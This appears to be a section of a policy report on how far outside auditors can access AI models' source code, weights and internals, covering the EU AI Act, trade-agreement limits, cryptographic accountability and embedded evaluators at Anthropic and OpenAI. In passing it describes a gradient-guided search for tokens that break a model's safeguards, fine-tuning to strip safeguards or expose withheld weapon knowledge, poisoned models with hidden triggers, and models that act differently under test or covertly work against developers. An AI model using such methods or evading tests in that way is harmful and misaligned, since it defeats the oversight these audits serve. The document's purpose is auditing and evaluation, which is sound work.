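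Authorities will have little occasion to use the source-code power before December 2, 2027. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the requirements for eight categories of high-risk use by 16 months, to that date. Other high-risk systems, mainly AI in products already covered by their own safety rules, have until August 2028. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time.

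### Trade agreements that restrict demands for code

Some trade agreements limit when a government may ask for source code. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, prohibits a government from demanding the source code of software owned by a person or company from another member country, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. The article makes an exception for regulators and courts that need the code for a specific investigation, inspection, enforcement action or court case, provided they protect it from unauthorized disclosure.

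Mexico could therefore demand an American lender's code to investigate a discrimination complaint, but it could not require every American lender to file its code before doing business. A power like the one in the AI Act, which authorities use case by case by making a reasoned request, would fit the exception much better than a licensing scheme that required all software to be inspected in advance.

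The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a narrower ban on requiring access to source code. It covers only mass-market software, leaves out software for critical infrastructure and does not mention algorithms. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for such a ban in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies.

The USMCA clause arguably doesn't protect learned weights. They are not source code, and the agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps, which nobody can usually state for a trained model. On this reading, the ban protects the code that runs a model but not the weights, which are usually worth far more to a competitor. A developer could reply that the weights are part of the software.

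### Accountability without disclosure

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and six colleagues argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an organization accountable for automated decisions. One of their examples is the annual lottery for American immigrant visas. In 2011 the State Department cancelled the results because a programming error meant that about 90% of the winners had applied in the first two days.

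Someone who read the code might have caught that error. But the code could not show a losing applicant that officials had really used this program, or that they had not run it again and again until a friend won. That is why disclosure is not sufficient. To show that it is not necessary either, Kroll and colleagues described how cryptography could let applicants check a lottery whose code stays secret:

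1. Before the draw, the agency publishes a commitment to its program and to a secret random number. The commitment is a short code that reveals neither of them, but the agency cannot later substitute a different program or number without detection.
2. After applications close, the agency combines its secret number with one that comes from a public event, such as a roll of dice in front of witnesses. Neither the agency nor the witnesses can then steer the draw.
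3. For each applicant, the agency supplies a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces anyone who checks it that the committed program produced the result, without revealing the program or other people's data.

The same method can work for weights, although the proofs take far more computation than running the model. A developer could use it to prove that it served the same model to an auditor and to the public. But an organization can apply a bad rule consistently, so an auditor would still have to find out what the weights do. Kroll and colleagues therefore want designers to decide in advance which properties they will have to prove. This is realistic for a lottery, where people can define fairness exactly, but much less so for a chatbot's advice.

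### Access to weights and internals

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues distinguished several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) and argued that auditors need much deeper access.

| Access | What auditors can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to inputs they choose |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers as well, such as token probabilities |
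| White-box | The weights, all internal activity, gradients and the ability to fine-tune |
| Outside-the-box | Training code and data, documentation, internal test results and staff |

Gradients make the search for harmful behaviour much faster. Suppose an auditor is looking for 20 tokens that make a model's safeguards fail when added to a request. With DeepSeek V4 Pro's vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, testing every way to replace one of the 20 would take about 2.6 million runs. With white-box access, one forward and one backward pass give a rough estimate of how much each replacement would help, so the auditor can test only the most promising ones.

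Auditors can also use fine-tuning to find out whether a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon lacks the information or has learned to withhold it. Conversation alone often can't settle this. If the model gives correct instructions after brief fine-tuning, it already contained the information, and a thief or a clever user might be able to extract it too.

Source code is a form of outside-the-box access and is useful together with other evidence. In the Google training run that mistakenly penalized a model's written reasoning, an auditor with the training code and its settings might have spotted the mistake. The auditor would also have needed the model's outputs to learn how the penalty changed its behaviour.

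Auditors do not always need full access. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* found that insufficient access often limits outside research, but the access researchers need varies greatly with their subject. Having a model's weights also does not guarantee an answer, since GPT-6 Astra never found the trigger in the poisoned models it examined.

### Reasons for secrecy

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the finished product, can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, and cannot be made to give it back. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars and cites concerns about national security and misuse. Training code is sensitive because competitors can learn from it how to build a better model. Kroll and colleagues add that publishing some rules would defeat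 their purpose, for example by showing tax cheats what triggers an audit.

Every organization with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, someone probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it called them near-misses and increased its spending on security.

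These are good reasons not to publish weights or send copies to every auditor, but weaker reasons to refuse inspection. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can work on a developer's premises, or run white-box tests through an interface without downloading the weights. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train a model to pass.

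### What outside assessors received in late 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies backed Dario Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside their companies. Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for dangers that arise while a company is still training it or using it internally. Some models can also recognize a test and behave differently in it.

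Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members got company computers, workspace and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic does not pay METR for the work and cannot veto its reports, but it can require redactions.

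OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. It listed source code among the resources they may receive, along with training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for most of the assessors, and Transluce describes its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

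| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of training and monitoring, and researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training on scored tasks | Answers from checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
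| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | The internals of models |

Source code could help auditors with part of their work. Apollo Research, for example, wants to check that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, and the training code contains some of the scoring rules. Apollo's assessors also need records of what a model did to find out whether it has attempted subversion.

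These assessors work under considerable limits. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

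METR's reports on Anthropic show that an auditor given more access may be able to publish less of its evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, although the older terms that applied let it veto publication. Two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, for which it had seen extensive internal data. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

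METR was able to disagree with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could also identify which conclusions depended on hidden evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders who would have read it differently cannot check it.
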